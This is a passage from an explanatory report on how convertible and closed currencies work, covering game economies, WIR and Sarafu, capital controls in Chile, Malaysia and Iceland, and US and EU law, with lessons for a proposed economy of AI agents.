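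But running the exchange also helped Blizzard contain the damage. It shut the American auction houses, fixed the bug the same day and soon recovered more than 85% of the excess gold. It also intercepted the exploiters' earnings and promised to give the money to charity. Blizzard could have traced only the gold, not the dollars, if the sales had gone through an outside broker.

### Second Life and the failure of Ginko

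In Second Life, a virtual world, people build things, run businesses and buy land, so a convertible currency works better there than it did in Diablo. In 2007 one US dollar was worth about 250 to 270 Linden dollars. Linden Lab, which runs Second Life, generally let residents make their own financial arrangements, and nearly thirty lenders had opened there.

The best-known *Second Life* bank was Ginko Financial, run by someone who used the name Nicholas Portocarrero. It first offered depositors 0.19% a day, then reduced this to 0.10%, according to MediaVillage's *Second Life Bank Collapse*. Compounded, those rates come to about 100% and 44% a year. To pay 44% on deposits worth $750,000, a bank would have to earn $330,000 a year, plus enough to cover its costs and any bad loans.

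In the summer of 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, which removed about 5% of Second Life's economy (MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007)). Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money from Ginko, a bank that didn't have enough to pay them. The ban may have started the run, perhaps because casinos needed their deposits back, but Ginko promised such high interest that it was likely to fail anyway. LiveScience's *Bank Run* puts the losses at about $750,000. MediaVillage reports that at least 18,000 members were affected, which would make the average loss no more than about $42. Some people lost more, including one depositor who had built up 39,000 Linden dollars, worth $144, according to MIT Technology Review.

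The swindle at EVE Online's bank happened even though players had no official way to cash out, so convertibility did not by itself cause Ginko's failure. But it did change who could lose and how much, since people had legally paid US dollars for the money they deposited with Ginko.

Linden Lab responded in January 2008 by allowing only chartered banks and closing about a dozen others. By then it had received complaints about several more banks, some offering as much as 60% annual interest (Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*). The closures led to another rush of withdrawals, according to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*. Linden Lab had kept its currency convertible without checking who was taking deposits in it, and by the time it stepped in, customers of the remaining banks could lose money too.

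### Which responses would work for agents

Bans did the least harm to honest players but only slowed the gold sellers, because new accounts cost almost nothing. Bans would work better in an agent economy that ties every agent to a verified owner, since a banned owner could not return under another name.

RuneScape's limit on gifts had a stronger effect, but it would be hard to copy in an agent economy. It would have blocked the payment in the holiday-room example, where agent A receives money for giving way and hands over nothing with a market price. If the operator exempted concessions and services, a gold seller's agent could deliver credits by paying the buyer's agent for worthless advice. Jagex could set an official price for every sword, but pricing would be harder in an agent economy because agents would often sell things that nobody had sold before.

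An official exchange lets the operator see both the in-game transfer and the real-money payment. The operator can then charge a fee, refuse a suspicious withdrawal or hold the proceeds of a fraud, as Blizzard did. But it also has to protect people from bugs and bad banks, which would otherwise cause losses mostly inside the market. High fees don't necessarily drive people back to unofficial brokers, although Diablo III's auction houses lasted less than two years.

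Selling something like Bonds would be a compromise that let people buy credits legally without requiring the operator to pay out dollars. It would take some customers away from the brokers. But while most of the demand in a game comes from players who want to buy gold, many owners of agents would want to sell their credits for dollars, and Bonds would give them no legal way to do that.

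## Can a currency work if it converts only in part?

A currency can work for decades even if its holders have no official way to cash it in. Small Swiss businesses have paid one another in WIR, a currency of this kind, since 1934. But WIR is tiny compared with the franc, and the amount in circulation has fallen by 61% since 1994. The groups that issue currencies like WIR restrict cashing out to help the people and businesses that use them, whereas game companies restrict it to protect a game.

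If a baker earns credits that only local businesses accept, she has to spend them locally, and so does whoever she pays. She could spend euros entirely with a distant wholesaler, leaving nothing for other local businesses. Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025* argues similarly that, on a national scale, WIR keeps orders in Switzerland and makes firms less dependent on foreign markets. Accepting local credits also leaves the baker with fewer suppliers to choose from.

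The other attraction is credit. In a recession, two firms may need each other's work while neither has cash or can get a bank loan. A shared credit system lets them trade anyway.

### How WIR credit works

A WIR member can spend money it doesn't have, up to an overdraft limit set by the bank. Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, explains why this helps firms that could not barter. Suppose a carpenter needs timber, the sawmill needs its truck repaired, and the garage needs shelves. No two of them can barter, because in each pair only one firm has something the other wants. If each job costs 10,000 WIR, their accounts change as follows:

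| Transaction | Carpenter | Sawmill | Garage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter buys timber | −10,000 | +10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sawmill pays for the repair | −10,000 | 0 | +10,000 | 0 |
| Garage pays for the shelves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first purchase creates 10,000 WIR and the last one cancels it. The sawmill receives final payment in WIR and can spend it immediately at any firm that accepts WIR, whereas with ordinary trade credit it would have to wait for the carpenter to pay in francs.

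The bank also makes longer loans in WIR. Studer's *WIR and the Swiss National Economy* (1998) reports that members owed 885 million at the end of 1997 and paid average interest of 2%, while holders of WIR earned none. Bank WIR's *Starkes Zinsergebnis, starke VIAC-Ergebnisse* (2026) puts WIR loans at 433 million at the end of 2025, of which 83% were mortgages. Customers held only 352 million WIR, so together they could not have repaid all the loans from their WIR accounts.

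Sardex, in Sardinia, is also credit among businesses that they cannot convert into ordinary money.

### What WIR is worth in francs

Members quote WIR prices in francs, but the bank does not redeem WIR for francs. Until 1973, members could sell unwanted WIR to one another for francs, usually at what Stodder calls a "substantial discount". The bank then banned these sales, though some continued.

Stodder gives no figure for that discount, but he compared the prices of 20 used cars on a WIR website in 2008 with those of similar cars in Britain. The WIR price was 47% higher on average. By that measure, one WIR franc bought what 68 centimes would buy in Britain, a discount of about 32%. Stodder used the highest British price where there were several, which should make the gap look smaller. Even so, asking prices for 20 cars, compared across two countries, give only a rough idea of the discount.

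Members can use cars to get around the ban. A firm with too much WIR can buy a car with it and sell the car for francs, at a loss similar to the discount.

### Does WIR turnover rise in recessions?

Stodder tested this with annual records from 1948 to 2003. In his main regression, which allows for the long-term growth of both WIR and the Swiss economy, when economic growth was one percentage point lower, WIR turnover grew about 0.75 points faster the following year. Some of the increase seems to have reversed a year later. His tests also showed signs of a pattern the regression had missed, so the estimate is less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

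He argues that the effect weakened after the 1973 ban because WIR became less useful. Before then, a 10% rise in the number of unemployed was followed by a rise of about 0.8% in WIR turnover. Afterwards the figure was 0.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The results for economic growth are less clear, since the effect was larger after 1973 in one of the three versions. The world's system of fixed exchange rates also collapsed around that time, and the bank began to exclude large businesses. The ban may have weakened WIR's effect, but these data can't separate the ban's influence from that of the other changes.

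Later work supports the basic finding. *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits* (Stodder and Lietaer, 2016) found that in recessions, larger firms hold more WIR and smaller ones spend it faster. *Currency Pluralism and Economic Stability* (Kalinowski, 2011) adds that small firms go back to francs when conditions improve. WIR is therefore mostly a fallback. It can help its members through a bad year, but in 2003 it amounted to less than 0.2% of the Swiss money supply, too little to steady the whole economy.

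### Where Sarafu circulated

Sarafu is a digital currency that people in Kenya use through their mobile phones. Users considered one Sarafu worth about one Kenyan shilling, but *Holding Periods* (2022) describes the currency as almost completely closed to exchange with the shilling. As one exception, Grassroots Economics, the non-profit behind Sarafu, sometimes gave savings groups donated food or shillings in return for it.

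Sarafu's payment records are unusually complete. Mattsson, Criscione and Takes (2022), in *Circulation of a digital community currency*, analysed 421,329 payments, totalling 293.7 million Sarafu, among 40,657 accounts between January 2020 and June 2021. They used an algorithm to group the accounts so that money moving at random along the recorded payments would tend to stay within a group.

The five largest clusters contained 99.7% of all spending. At a finer level, 37 clusters of at least 100 accounts contained 96.5%. Four of the five largest clusters each matched a single area, although the algorithm did not use people's locations. This suggests that the clusters reflect real trading communities, though such an algorithm will find groups in almost any payment data. Within the finer clusters, an average user could trade with about 2,000 others, two-thirds of whom did a different kind of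 work. Mattsson and colleagues also found far more short loops of payments than chance would produce, like the one between the carpenter, the sawmill and the garage. Earlier research on Sardex found that such loops became more common over two years.

This doesn't prove that Sarafu caused spending to stay local. People in a Kenyan village may spend most of their shillings nearby too, and the study had no data on shilling payments for comparison.

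Sarafu also grew in a crisis. From April 2020, as the pandemic disrupted work, monthly spending rose to almost ten times its February level. This is weaker evidence than the Swiss regressions, because Grassroots Economics was also creating money for new users. Each new account came with 400 Sarafu, later reduced to 50, and users could earn more by trading or referring others.

### Why some attempts fail

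The Kenyan Red Cross introduced Sarafu in a Nairobi slum in spring 2020 and in Kisauni, a district of Mombasa, in early 2021. Many people in Kisauni opened accounts, but Mattsson and colleagues found that spending did not take off as it had in Nairobi. Convertibility can't explain the difference, because both places used the same currency. The most likely reason is timing, since the Nairobi campaign began just as the pandemic cut people's incomes. Smaller gifts to new users in Kisauni may also have contributed.

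Sarafu's paper predecessors began in 2010, and their main problem was cost. *Affordances of Digital and Blockchain-based Community Currencies* (2025) reports that they helped local trade but were expensive and awkward to run, and that people forgot their notes at home.

WIR's decline has more to do with size. The amount in circulation peaked at 904 million in 1994, when each unit changed hands about 2.8 times a year. By 2003, circulation had fallen to 784 million and each unit changed hands 2.1 times a year. According to a newspaper report summarised on niepelt.ch, many firms closed their accounts after the bank required them to accept WIR for at least 3% of their sales. The rule was presumably meant to make WIR easier to spend, but each firm that left gave the others one less place to spend it. The lack of conversion makes this worse, because members who run out of places to spend WIR can't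 simply cash it in. They can also now do ordinary banking with the same bank, which entered franc banking about 25 years ago and holds more than 12 times as much in franc deposits as in WIR.

### Three ways to discourage exit

The Chiemgauer, a regional currency in Bavaria, is more permeable than WIR. Holders can pay a fee to exchange it for euros, and it loses value if they keep it.

Suppose a café has 1,000 credits, which normally buy as much as €1,000, and the issuer charges a 5% exit fee to convert them. The café can spend the credits on flour from a local mill or convert them to €950. If an outside supplier sells the same flour for €970, the café stays with the mill, but if the outside price is €940, it converts its credits, buys the flour and has €10 left. The fee therefore protects the mill only until an outside supplier is more than 5% cheaper.

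A fee is particularly effective against rapid trading across the boundary. A speculator who bought credits and converted them back 20 times at a constant price would have 36% of the original money left. A cap on daily conversion would not impose this cost on each trade.

A 5% fee deters conversion much less in a panic. A holder who expects credits to lose 30% of their value will pay 5% to get out. Suppose the issuer has €900,000 to back 1,000,000 credits, and holders convert half of them at 95 cents each. That costs €475,000 and leaves €425,000, or 85 cents for each remaining credit. With a 10% fee, those who left and those who stayed would both have 90 cents per credit. The fee has to match the shortfall to remove the advantage of leaving first, so the issuer would have to know the size of the shortfall and admit it.

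A holding charge, or demurrage, discourages hoarding. Silvio Gesell, the economist whose ideas inspired WIR, took the term from shipping, where it means a payment for delay. WIR had such a charge until 1948. The table compares a 2% quarterly charge with the other two methods, using the café's 1,000 credits and assuming they would sell at a 30% discount if there were no official exit.

| What the café does | 5% exit fee | No official exit | 2% quarterly charge, free exit |
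|---|---|---|---|
| Spends the credits inside now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spends them inside after a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 922 |
| Leaves now | 950 | 700 | 1,000 |

On its own, a holding charge can make the boundary more permeable, because a café with nothing to buy does best to cash out at once. Adding a 5% exit fee discourages this only if the café expects a short wait. Over nine months, the holding charge would take 5.9% of its balance, so it would still do better to cash out. The charge would also penalise agent A from the holiday-room example for saving its concession fee until its user needed something more important.

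Refusing conversion is the strongest barrier of the three, and the issuer needs no reserves, as in games. But the issuer has little control over the currency's price outside the system. If confidence fell and the discount grew from 30% to 60%, the café would get €400 instead of €700 for selling its balance.

### Community currencies for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use community currencies to pursue the goals of a town or of a group with a common interest. They expect local goals to be easier to agree on and define in detail. Such a currency could help a community share computing power more equally, or spread the environmental burden of data centres more evenly between places. A community could also use it to pay residents a basic income. An agent could give a cryptographic proof that its owner lives there without revealing who the owner is.

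The principles they draw on include fast circulation, as well as the ban or low limit on exchange described earlier. They acknowledge that the right principles are still an open question and that large currencies may behave differently from small ones.

They also cite the Sarafu research as evidence that cooperative groups form naturally around local currencies. However, the currency probably wasn't what separated the groups in Kenya. Before 2020, Grassroots Economics ran several local currencies that hardly interacted. After it merged them into Sarafu, most money still stayed in its own area, probably because people bought food and transport from neighbours and belonged to local savings groups.

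Agents have no neighbours or local loyalties. An agent asked to find the cheapest translation has no reason to favour a local seller, and it can compare thousands of others in seconds. The currency's rules would have to provide the separation that distance provided in Kenya. An owner who wants to support local business could tell the agent to pay up to 3% more for it, but that instruction would work just as well in euros. Tomašev and colleagues accept that ordinary currencies might achieve the same local goals.

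A credit system would be harder to copy than a prepaid currency. The Swiss bank can secure a loan on a building, but if every new agent could overdraw by 100 credits, someone could create 1,000 disposable agents, spend 100,000 credits and never repay them. Verifying who owns each agent would help too, but requiring a deposit would make credit less useful to owners short of cash.

Mattsson and colleagues suggest that organisers could strengthen a community currency by finding the missing trades that would complete a loop. Agents could do this more easily than Swiss carpenters because they could search thousands of firms for such loops. Members would then have less trouble spending credits they can't cash in. But agents could just as easily search for goods to buy with credits and resell for dollars.

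## What have capital controls achieved?

Capital controls have changed the kind of money that enters a country more than the amount. They have a poor record of keeping money in during a crisis, but Malaysia managed it in 1998 and Iceland after 2008, though Iceland took more than 12 years to remove its last restrictions.

A capital control is a rule, tax or fee that limits lending, investment and saving across a country's border, but usually not payments for imports and exports. Klein (2012), in *Capital Controls*, defines the term more narrowly, counting only measures that treat residents and foreigners differently. The Swiss bank that issues WIR can refuse to redeem it, but its members also use the franc. A government that restricts conversion affects the main money most of its citizens have.

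### Why governments use them

A government that fixes its exchange rate and lets money cross the border freely can't also choose its interest rate. Economists call this the trilemma, because a country can have only two of the three.

Suppose a central bank fixes the peso at 10 to the dollar, and peso deposits pay 8% while dollar deposits pay 3%. Investors will borrow dollars and convert them into pesos to earn the extra 5%. To keep the exchange rate at 10, the central bank has to create pesos to buy those dollars, and the new pesos push the peso interest rate back down. If the central bank set the peso rate at 1%, people would sell pesos until the bank ran out of dollars. In theory, a capital control lets the central bank choose both the interest rate and the exchange rate.

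The operator of an agent economy would face a similar choice. If it promised to exchange credits and dollars one for one without limit, its users would decide how many credits existed. Feeding America can match its supply of shares to its supply of food because nobody can buy the shares or cash them in.

Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff (2011), in *Capital Controls*, add other motives for controls. Foreign money can strengthen a currency until exporters struggle to compete, inflate asset prices, or leave suddenly.

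### Kinds of control

A price control makes moving money across a border more expensive, while a quantity control forbids or caps it. Either kind can apply to money coming in or going out.

| | Money coming in | Money going out |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Chile's unpaid deposit (1991–98), Brazil's tax on share purchases (2009) | Malaysia's exit levy (1999) |
| **Quantity** | Malaysia's limits on selling short-term securities to foreigners (1994) | Malaysia's one-year exit ban (1998), Iceland's currency restrictions (2008) |

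Klein also distinguishes "walls", which are broad and long-lasting, from "gates", which a government closes for a time and usually only to certain flows. (These differ from the permanent checkpoints in plans for agent economies.) A gate interferes less with useful investment, but people may evade it, because those who have already used foreign markets know how to get around it and the government may lack the staff and records to enforce it. The government may also close it too late, because there is political resistance to ending a boom that people are enjoying.

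### Chile's charge on short stays

In June 1991 Chile began requiring anyone who borrowed abroad to deposit 20% of the loan at the central bank, which paid no interest on it. In 1992 Chile raised the share to 30% and fixed the holding period at a year, however short the loan. *Controls on Capital Inflows* (De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés, 2000) shows how this made short-term loans expensive.

Suppose an investor borrows $100 abroad at 5% and brings it to Chile. She deposits $30 and invests the other $70. The interest on the $30 costs her $1.50 over the year, which is 2.1% of the $70. If she takes the $70 out after a month, the deposit still has to stay for the year and still costs $1.50, so she has paid 2.1% for one month, or about 26% at an annual rate. With *u* for the share deposited, *i* for the foreign interest rate, *h* for the months the deposit is held and *k* for the months the money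 stays, the approximate annual cost is:

*i* × *u*/(1 − *u*) × *h*/*k*

| Length of stay | Annual cost, with a 30% deposit for a year and 5% interest |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 25.7% |
| 3 months | 8.6% |
| 1 year | 2.1% |
| 3 years | 0.7% |

Holding the deposit for a fixed year matters more than raising the share of the loan that must be deposited. Under the 1991 rule, the deposit lasted as long as the loan, with a minimum of three months, so it would have added only 3.75%, at an annual rate, to the cost of a one-month loan.

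Investors soon found ways to pay less. For a time, they could make the deposit in any currency, and they gave up less interest by choosing yen. If yen paid 1% and dollars 5%, this cut the cost by about four-fifths. Investors used this option in the second half of 1994, and from January 1995 Chile accepted only dollars. It also had to close another loophole by extending the rule to certain shares traded abroad. In 1998, when investors were selling the peso, Chile cut the deposit to 10% in June and to zero in September.

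### Did Chile's rule work?

Chile's rule seems to have made foreign money stay longer without reducing the total. De Gregorio and colleagues estimated that it lowered short-term inflows by 0.5% to 1% of GDP a quarter but found no significant effect on total inflows. Short-term debt fell from 19% of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 5% in 1997. The rule also seems to have let the central bank keep interest rates somewhat higher, but its effect on the exchange rate was unclear.

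Some borrowers may have relabelled short loans as long ones. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because international banking data, which use much the same definitions for every country, also show Chile's short-term share falling while the share rose in most emerging markets. But Chile also required foreign investors to keep their money in the country for at least a year (three years before 1992), and the study did not separate the effect of that rule.

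The finding on volume is disputed. Tapia and Ffrench-Davis conclude in *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls* that the deposit also reduced total inflows, despite evasion.

Smaller firms probably bore much of the cost, since they couldn't issue long-term bonds abroad. *One Cost of the Chilean Capital Controls* (Forbes, 2003) found that smaller listed companies had significant trouble raising money while the rule was in force, but not before or after. *Capital controls and firm performance* (Andreasen, Bauducco and Dardati, 2024) found the worst effects among exporters in industries that need a lot of capital.

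Chile also had advantages that many countries lack: strong public finances, little corruption, long experience with controls, and foreigners eager to invest. De Gregorio and colleagues warn that controls can't stop a run once it has started, and that they might make it worse.

### Taxes on each crossing

A tax on each crossing, like an exit fee on a local currency, also falls most heavily on short stays. In 1972 the economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on every currency exchange. At 0.5% per exchange, a trader who moved in and out of a currency on 250 days a year would pay about 250% of the sum traded a year, while someone who stayed five years would pay about 0.2% a year. No government has enacted a general tax of this kind, according to Klein, but Brazil introduced a 2% tax on foreign purchases of existing shares in October 2009. A year later it raised the tax to 4% and then, within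 two weeks, to 6%.

Economists have tried to calculate the best rate for a tax on foreign borrowing. Each borrower adds slightly to the risk of a crash but doesn't pay for the harm to others, and the tax is meant to charge them for it. The estimates Klein reviews range from 0.44% to about 5%. He points out that investors may ignore such a small tax in a boom, when it is most needed. Someone who expects shares to rise 20% will still buy them if the tax is 2%.

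### Malaysia, Iceland and China

Malaysia and Iceland imposed emergency controls on money going out, whereas China's controls were long-standing.

| Country | Dates | Main restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | From September 1998, eased from February 1999 | Foreigners could not take investments out for a year | Speculation stopped, but the effect on the recovery is disputed |
| Iceland | 2008 to 2021, with households and firms largely free from March 2017 | Limits on buying foreign currency, except for trade | Exchange rate steadied, with repeated tightening and slow removal |
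| China | Throughout 1995–2010, the years Klein studied | Broad controls on inflows | No open period for comparison |

Malaysia's immediate problem was an offshore market in its currency, the ringgit. Speculators, mainly in Singapore, were borrowing ringgit to sell for dollars. At about 4.2 ringgit to the dollar, a loan of 4.2 million ringgit bought $1 million. If the ringgit fell to 5 within a month, repaying the loan with interest at 30% a year would cost about $861,000, leaving a profit of about $139,000. Lenders in Singapore were paying 20–40% interest on ringgit deposits, compared with about 11% at Malaysian banks, so money was leaving the country.

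On 1 September 1998 Malaysia required all sales of ringgit assets to go through authorised domestic firms, ordered holders of ringgit abroad to bring it back, and banned foreigners from taking their investments out of the country for a year. It also fixed the exchange rate at 3.80 ringgit to the dollar. At that rate, the same speculator would have lost about $133,000. The controls largely exempted trade and long-term direct investment. In February 1999 Malaysia replaced the ban with a levy.

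Kaplan and Rodrik (2002) report in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* that Malaysia was able to cut interest rates sharply and hold the exchange rate without a black market appearing. It is harder to say whether this helped the economy, because South Korea and Thailand recovered at about the same time with emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Kaplan and Rodrik argue that Malaysia's crisis came later than Thailand's and South Korea's. Their index of pressure on the currency and interest rates peaked in September 1997 for Thailand, January 1998 for South Korea and August 1998 for Malaysia. They found that Malaysia did better on growth, jobs, wages and share prices in the year after its emergency measures than the other countries did in the year after theirs. Comparing all the countries from September 1998 gave mixed results that were generally less favourable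 to Malaysia. The first comparison is more convincing if Malaysia would otherwise have needed an IMF loan, but some of Malaysia's advantage may have come from better conditions abroad in 1998. It also measures the effect of the whole package, including the new exchange rate and the interest-rate cuts, rather than the controls alone.

The controls also had political uses. The prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, dismissed his deputy and rival within hours of fixing the exchange rate, without having to worry about investors fleeing. Critics said the controls helped him rescue businesses connected to the government.

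Iceland imposed capital controls after its main banks failed in October 2008. By one estimate in Central Banking's *The role of reserves in Iceland's post-crisis recovery*, foreign institutions held króna deposits and government bonds worth 41% of the country's GDP at the end of that year. If they had all tried to sell at once, the króna could have fallen much further. According to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Capital controls*, the central bank told banks on 10 October to limit sales of foreign currency, but this wasn't enough, and parliament authorised full controls on 28 November.

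Iceland's exchange rate soon became less volatile after the country imposed capital controls. But *Curbing capital outflows*, a study using daily market data and other high-frequency data, found that the króna strengthened only from October 2009. It suggests that the controls were not effective until the authorities tightened their surveillance that autumn. The OECD (2013) reports that Iceland closed more loopholes in 2012 and removed the controls' expiry date in 2013. In March 2017 the government lifted the controls on households, firms and pension funds, and the central bank bought about 90 billion krónur from foreign holders (Government of Iceland, *Iceland Lifts Capital Controls*, 2017). Other foreign-held krónur remained restricted until 2019, and the last controls ended in 2021.

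China is the standard example of a wall. Some economists believe that its controls held down the value of its currency and protected it from financial crises. Klein's data cover 44 countries, ten of which, including China, restricted almost every kind of inflow from 1995 to 2010. On average, these ten grew faster than the others and had fewer signs of financial booms. But they were much poorer, with an average income of $4,902 per person, compared with $27,054 in the persistently open countries. After adjusting for income, Klein found little evidence that either walls or gates affected growth, booms or exchange rates. This doesn't show that China's controls failed, since their effect could differ from the average across ten countries.

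### How people evade controls

Trade is an obvious way around capital controls because most governments let importers buy foreign currency. Suppose an importer needs $1 million to pay for machines. He asks the foreign supplier to bill him for $1.2 million, buys $1.2 million at home, and has the supplier put the extra $200,000 in his account abroad. An exporter can do the same by understating a sale and leaving part of the payment overseas. But an IMF report that Kaplan and Rodrik cite found no sign of false invoices under Malaysia's controls and only a few reports of evasion of any kind.

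Offshore markets are a better documented problem. Before September 1998, speculators could bet against the ringgit without using a Malaysian bank, and the high interest they offered on ringgit made it hard for Malaysia to lower its own rates. Malaysia's controls succeeded because they closed the offshore market as well as the ordinary routes for moving money out of the country.

Residents could also use cryptocurrency to move money abroad. A resident could buy stablecoins with local money, send them abroad and sell them for dollars. If she bought them from another resident, the country would have no net outflow, because her foreign savings would replace the seller's. A net outflow occurs only if new stablecoins keep coming in, for example because exporters accept them instead of bringing home dollars. A government that watched only its banks would miss this outflow. When the IMF revised its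 position on capital controls in 2022, it left the effects of digital technology for later research.

### What the surveys found

Magud and colleagues combined more than 30 studies by scoring each one on four possible aims of capital controls. A study scored 1 for an aim if it found that the controls achieved it, −1 if it found that they did not, and 0 if it didn't address the question. In a second version, a rigorous statistical study counted ten times as much as a descriptive one.

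The survey found that controls on inflows kept foreign money in the country longer and gave central banks more freedom over interest rates. The controls may also have reduced pressure on exchange rates, but they did not seem to reduce net inflows. It found little systematic evidence that controls on outflows succeeded outside Malaysia. Malaysia stands out less in the detailed scores, where Spain and Thailand did better at reducing outflows and Malaysia led mainly on control of interest rates. The evidence is also narrow, since eleven of the studies covered Chile's inflow controls and only three countries had individual studies of outflow controls. The 2018 version of *Capital Controls* concludes that, more often than not, controls do not work in practice.

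Controls on outflows can also discourage money from coming in. *Effectiveness of Capital Outflow Restrictions* (2014) finds that, across 37 emerging economies, tighter restrictions reduced net outflows only where the economy was strong, institutions were good or existing controls were already fairly broad. Elsewhere, foreigners brought in so much less money that net outflows didn't fall. *Capital Controls on Outflows* (Chang, Fernández and Martinez, 2024) finds that such controls are associated with crises and lower growth. This doesn't show that the controls cause the damage, since governments often impose them in response to a crisis.

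In 2012 the IMF formally accepted that capital controls could help during surges of inflows and disruptive outflows, but said they should not replace fixing a country's economic policies. The IMF's *Review of the Institutional View on the Liberalization and Management of Capital Flows* (2022) kept that position and added that a country may sometimes restrict foreign borrowing before a surge begins, mainly when its firms earn local currency but owe dollars. If a firm owes $1 million and the dollar rises from 10 pesos to 15, its debt grows from 10 million pesos to 15 million while its income in pesos stays the same. The IMF says these restrictions should be targeted and temporary.

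### What would work for agents

An agent economy could copy Chile's deposit. Suppose an agent brings in $100,000, leaves $30,000 on deposit for a year and converts the rest into credits. If it cashes out and brings in another $100,000 every day, it will have $900,000 tied up in deposits after 30 days, compared with $30,000 for a user who converts once and stays. The deposit discourages rapid speculation without stopping agents from trading quickly inside the market. But it would be too small to deter an agent that expected credits to double in value. Agents might also find the equivalent of the yen loophole within minutes.

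The rule would also need an exemption for small purchases. Starting in late 1996, Chile exempted small foreign loans but also set an annual limit. An operator could enforce such a limit only if it knew who owned each agent.

Iceland's experience is a good argument for preparing controls before a crisis. The country took seven weeks to pass the necessary law and about a year to improve surveillance, whereas a run by agents could be over in minutes. An operator could build a deposit rule into its payment software with the rate set to zero, test it, and publish the conditions for raising the rate. Users might still leave early if they expected the rate to rise, so a modest permanent charge may be safer than one imposed only in an emergency.

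Other parts of these regimes would be hard to copy. Customs officers can compare a crate of machines with its invoice, but many of the services agents would trade are harder to price. A state can fine or imprison people who break its rules, while an operator can usually only freeze their credits, expel them or sue. Malaysia could order domestic firms to stop supporting trade in ringgit abroad. An operator can refuse transfers on its own ledger, but it can't stop outsiders from trading promises to deliver credits later.

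Most of a state's residents can't easily switch to another currency because they need the state's own for wages and taxes, but agents could move to a rival market as soon as the controls became expensive. An operator would therefore need help from the exchanges and banks outside its boundary. There is some evidence that such cooperation works between countries. *Regulating Capital Flows at Both Ends* (Ghosh, Qureshi and Sugawara, 2017) examined bank lending from 31 countries to 76 others and found that restrictions at either end were associated with smaller flows, and restrictions at both ends with even smaller ones.

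## Where does the law separate closed money from convertible money?

The law draws no single line between closed and convertible money. US rules on money transfer depend mainly on whether a currency has a value in ordinary money or substitutes for it. The EU's exemption for limited payment networks depends on where people can spend the currency. An issuer can't escape either set of rules just by refusing to redeem its credits. The currency's legal status also affects which outside exchanges must register and keep records, and an operator would need those exchanges' help to control the sandbox's boundary.

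### Why conversion matters in law

In 2012 the ECB sorted virtual currencies into closed, one-way and two-way types, all of them unregulated. It contrasted them with electronic money, which EU law already covered. Electronic money is a claim on its issuer, so someone who holds €10 of it can get €10 back. The issuer must receive at least as much ordinary money as the electronic money it issues. Other firms also accept electronic money as payment. By contrast, the issuer of a virtual currency decides how much of it exists and whether anyone can cash it in.

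The more easily people can convert a virtual currency into ordinary money, the more it can do what regulated money does, including moving criminal proceeds. E-gold, an early online currency backed by precious metals, could be traded for ordinary currencies. In 2008 its founder and two directors agreed to plead guilty to charges related to money laundering and running an unlicensed money transfer business.

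The ECB classifies currencies by their official rules, which people may not follow. It gave World of Warcraft gold as an example of a closed currency and classed air miles as one-way, but it noted an apparent black market in the gold and a possible one in air miles. Regulators and courts have since had to decide whether such sales make a currency convertible.

### The American test

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the US Treasury that writes rules against money laundering. FinCEN (2013) calls a virtual currency "convertible" if it has "an equivalent value in real currency" or acts as a substitute for it. Redemption isn't part of the definition, so a credit that people regularly sell for $1 could qualify even if its issuer never redeems it. FinCEN does not explain whether sales that break the issuer's rules count.

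A person's legal duties depend on their role. Users, who obtain the currency to buy goods or services, do not have to register. Exchangers trade the currency as a business, and administrators issue it and can withdraw it from circulation. Both are generally money transmitters if they buy, sell or transmit convertible currency, and money transmitters must register, keep records and report to the government. The administrator of a centrally run currency is also a money transmitter if it lets people transfer value to one another.

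This would affect the payment in the holiday-room example, because the two agents have different owners. If their credits count as convertible, the ledger's operator is probably a money transmitter, even if it never exchanges credits for dollars. The operator could avoid this by banning transfers, but then agent B could not pay agent A.

FinCEN supplemented its 2013 guidance in 2019. Both documents were still its published guidance in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026).

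### V-Bucks and the tax return

Coin Center's *A Duty to Answer* explains that the IRS, the US tax authority, based its definition of convertible virtual currency on FinCEN's. The IRS (2014) treats such currency as property, so spending it can create a taxable gain. If an agent's owner buys 1,000 credits for $1 each and the agent spends them when they are worth $1.20 each, the owner has gained $200. An agent that makes 10,000 small purchases a day could create 10,000 gains or losses a day for its owner to record.

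The Tax Adviser reports that the IRS website once listed Roblox and V-Bucks, the currency of the game Fortnite, as convertible currencies alongside Bitcoin. Engadget's *The IRS won't ask you to report 'Fortnite' V-Bucks on tax returns* (2020) reports that the IRS removed them in February 2020 and that its chief counsel called the listing an error. The IRS (2020) stated that players did not have to mention game currencies on their tax returns if the currencies were not convertible and did not leave the game.

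Fortnite's developer said players could not exchange V-Bucks for money, but GameSpot's *Declaring Fortnite, Roblox Virtual Currency For Tax Just Got Complicated* points out that Roblox lets players cash out its currency, Robux. In its correction, the IRS removed both names without explaining how to treat a game currency that players can cash out.

Later, more precise rules for brokers exempt some sales of blockchain tokens from reporting, including exchanges of one game token for another and the use of credits that only one seller accepts. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires that these tokens and credits not be "capable of" being transferred or used outside the game or the seller's network. A ban in the terms of use would probably not be enough if the software still allowed such transfers. Single-seller credits also don't qualify if the network lets people exchange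 them for cash or certain stablecoins at a market rate.

These narrow exemptions affect what a broker must report, not whether the owner owes tax. They don't cover credits in an ordinary database, which are outside the broker rules for digital tokens anyway. Chou, Daftary and colleagues (2024) write in *Closed Loop Transactions vs Limited Access Regulated Networks* that the government was wary of creating a broader exemption.

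### Europe's limited networks

EU payment law exempts money that people can use only in a limited way, such as fuel cards and meal vouchers. The money must be usable only on the issuer's premises, within a limited network of sellers, or for a very limited range of goods or services. (A separate exemption covers some instruments for social or tax purposes.)

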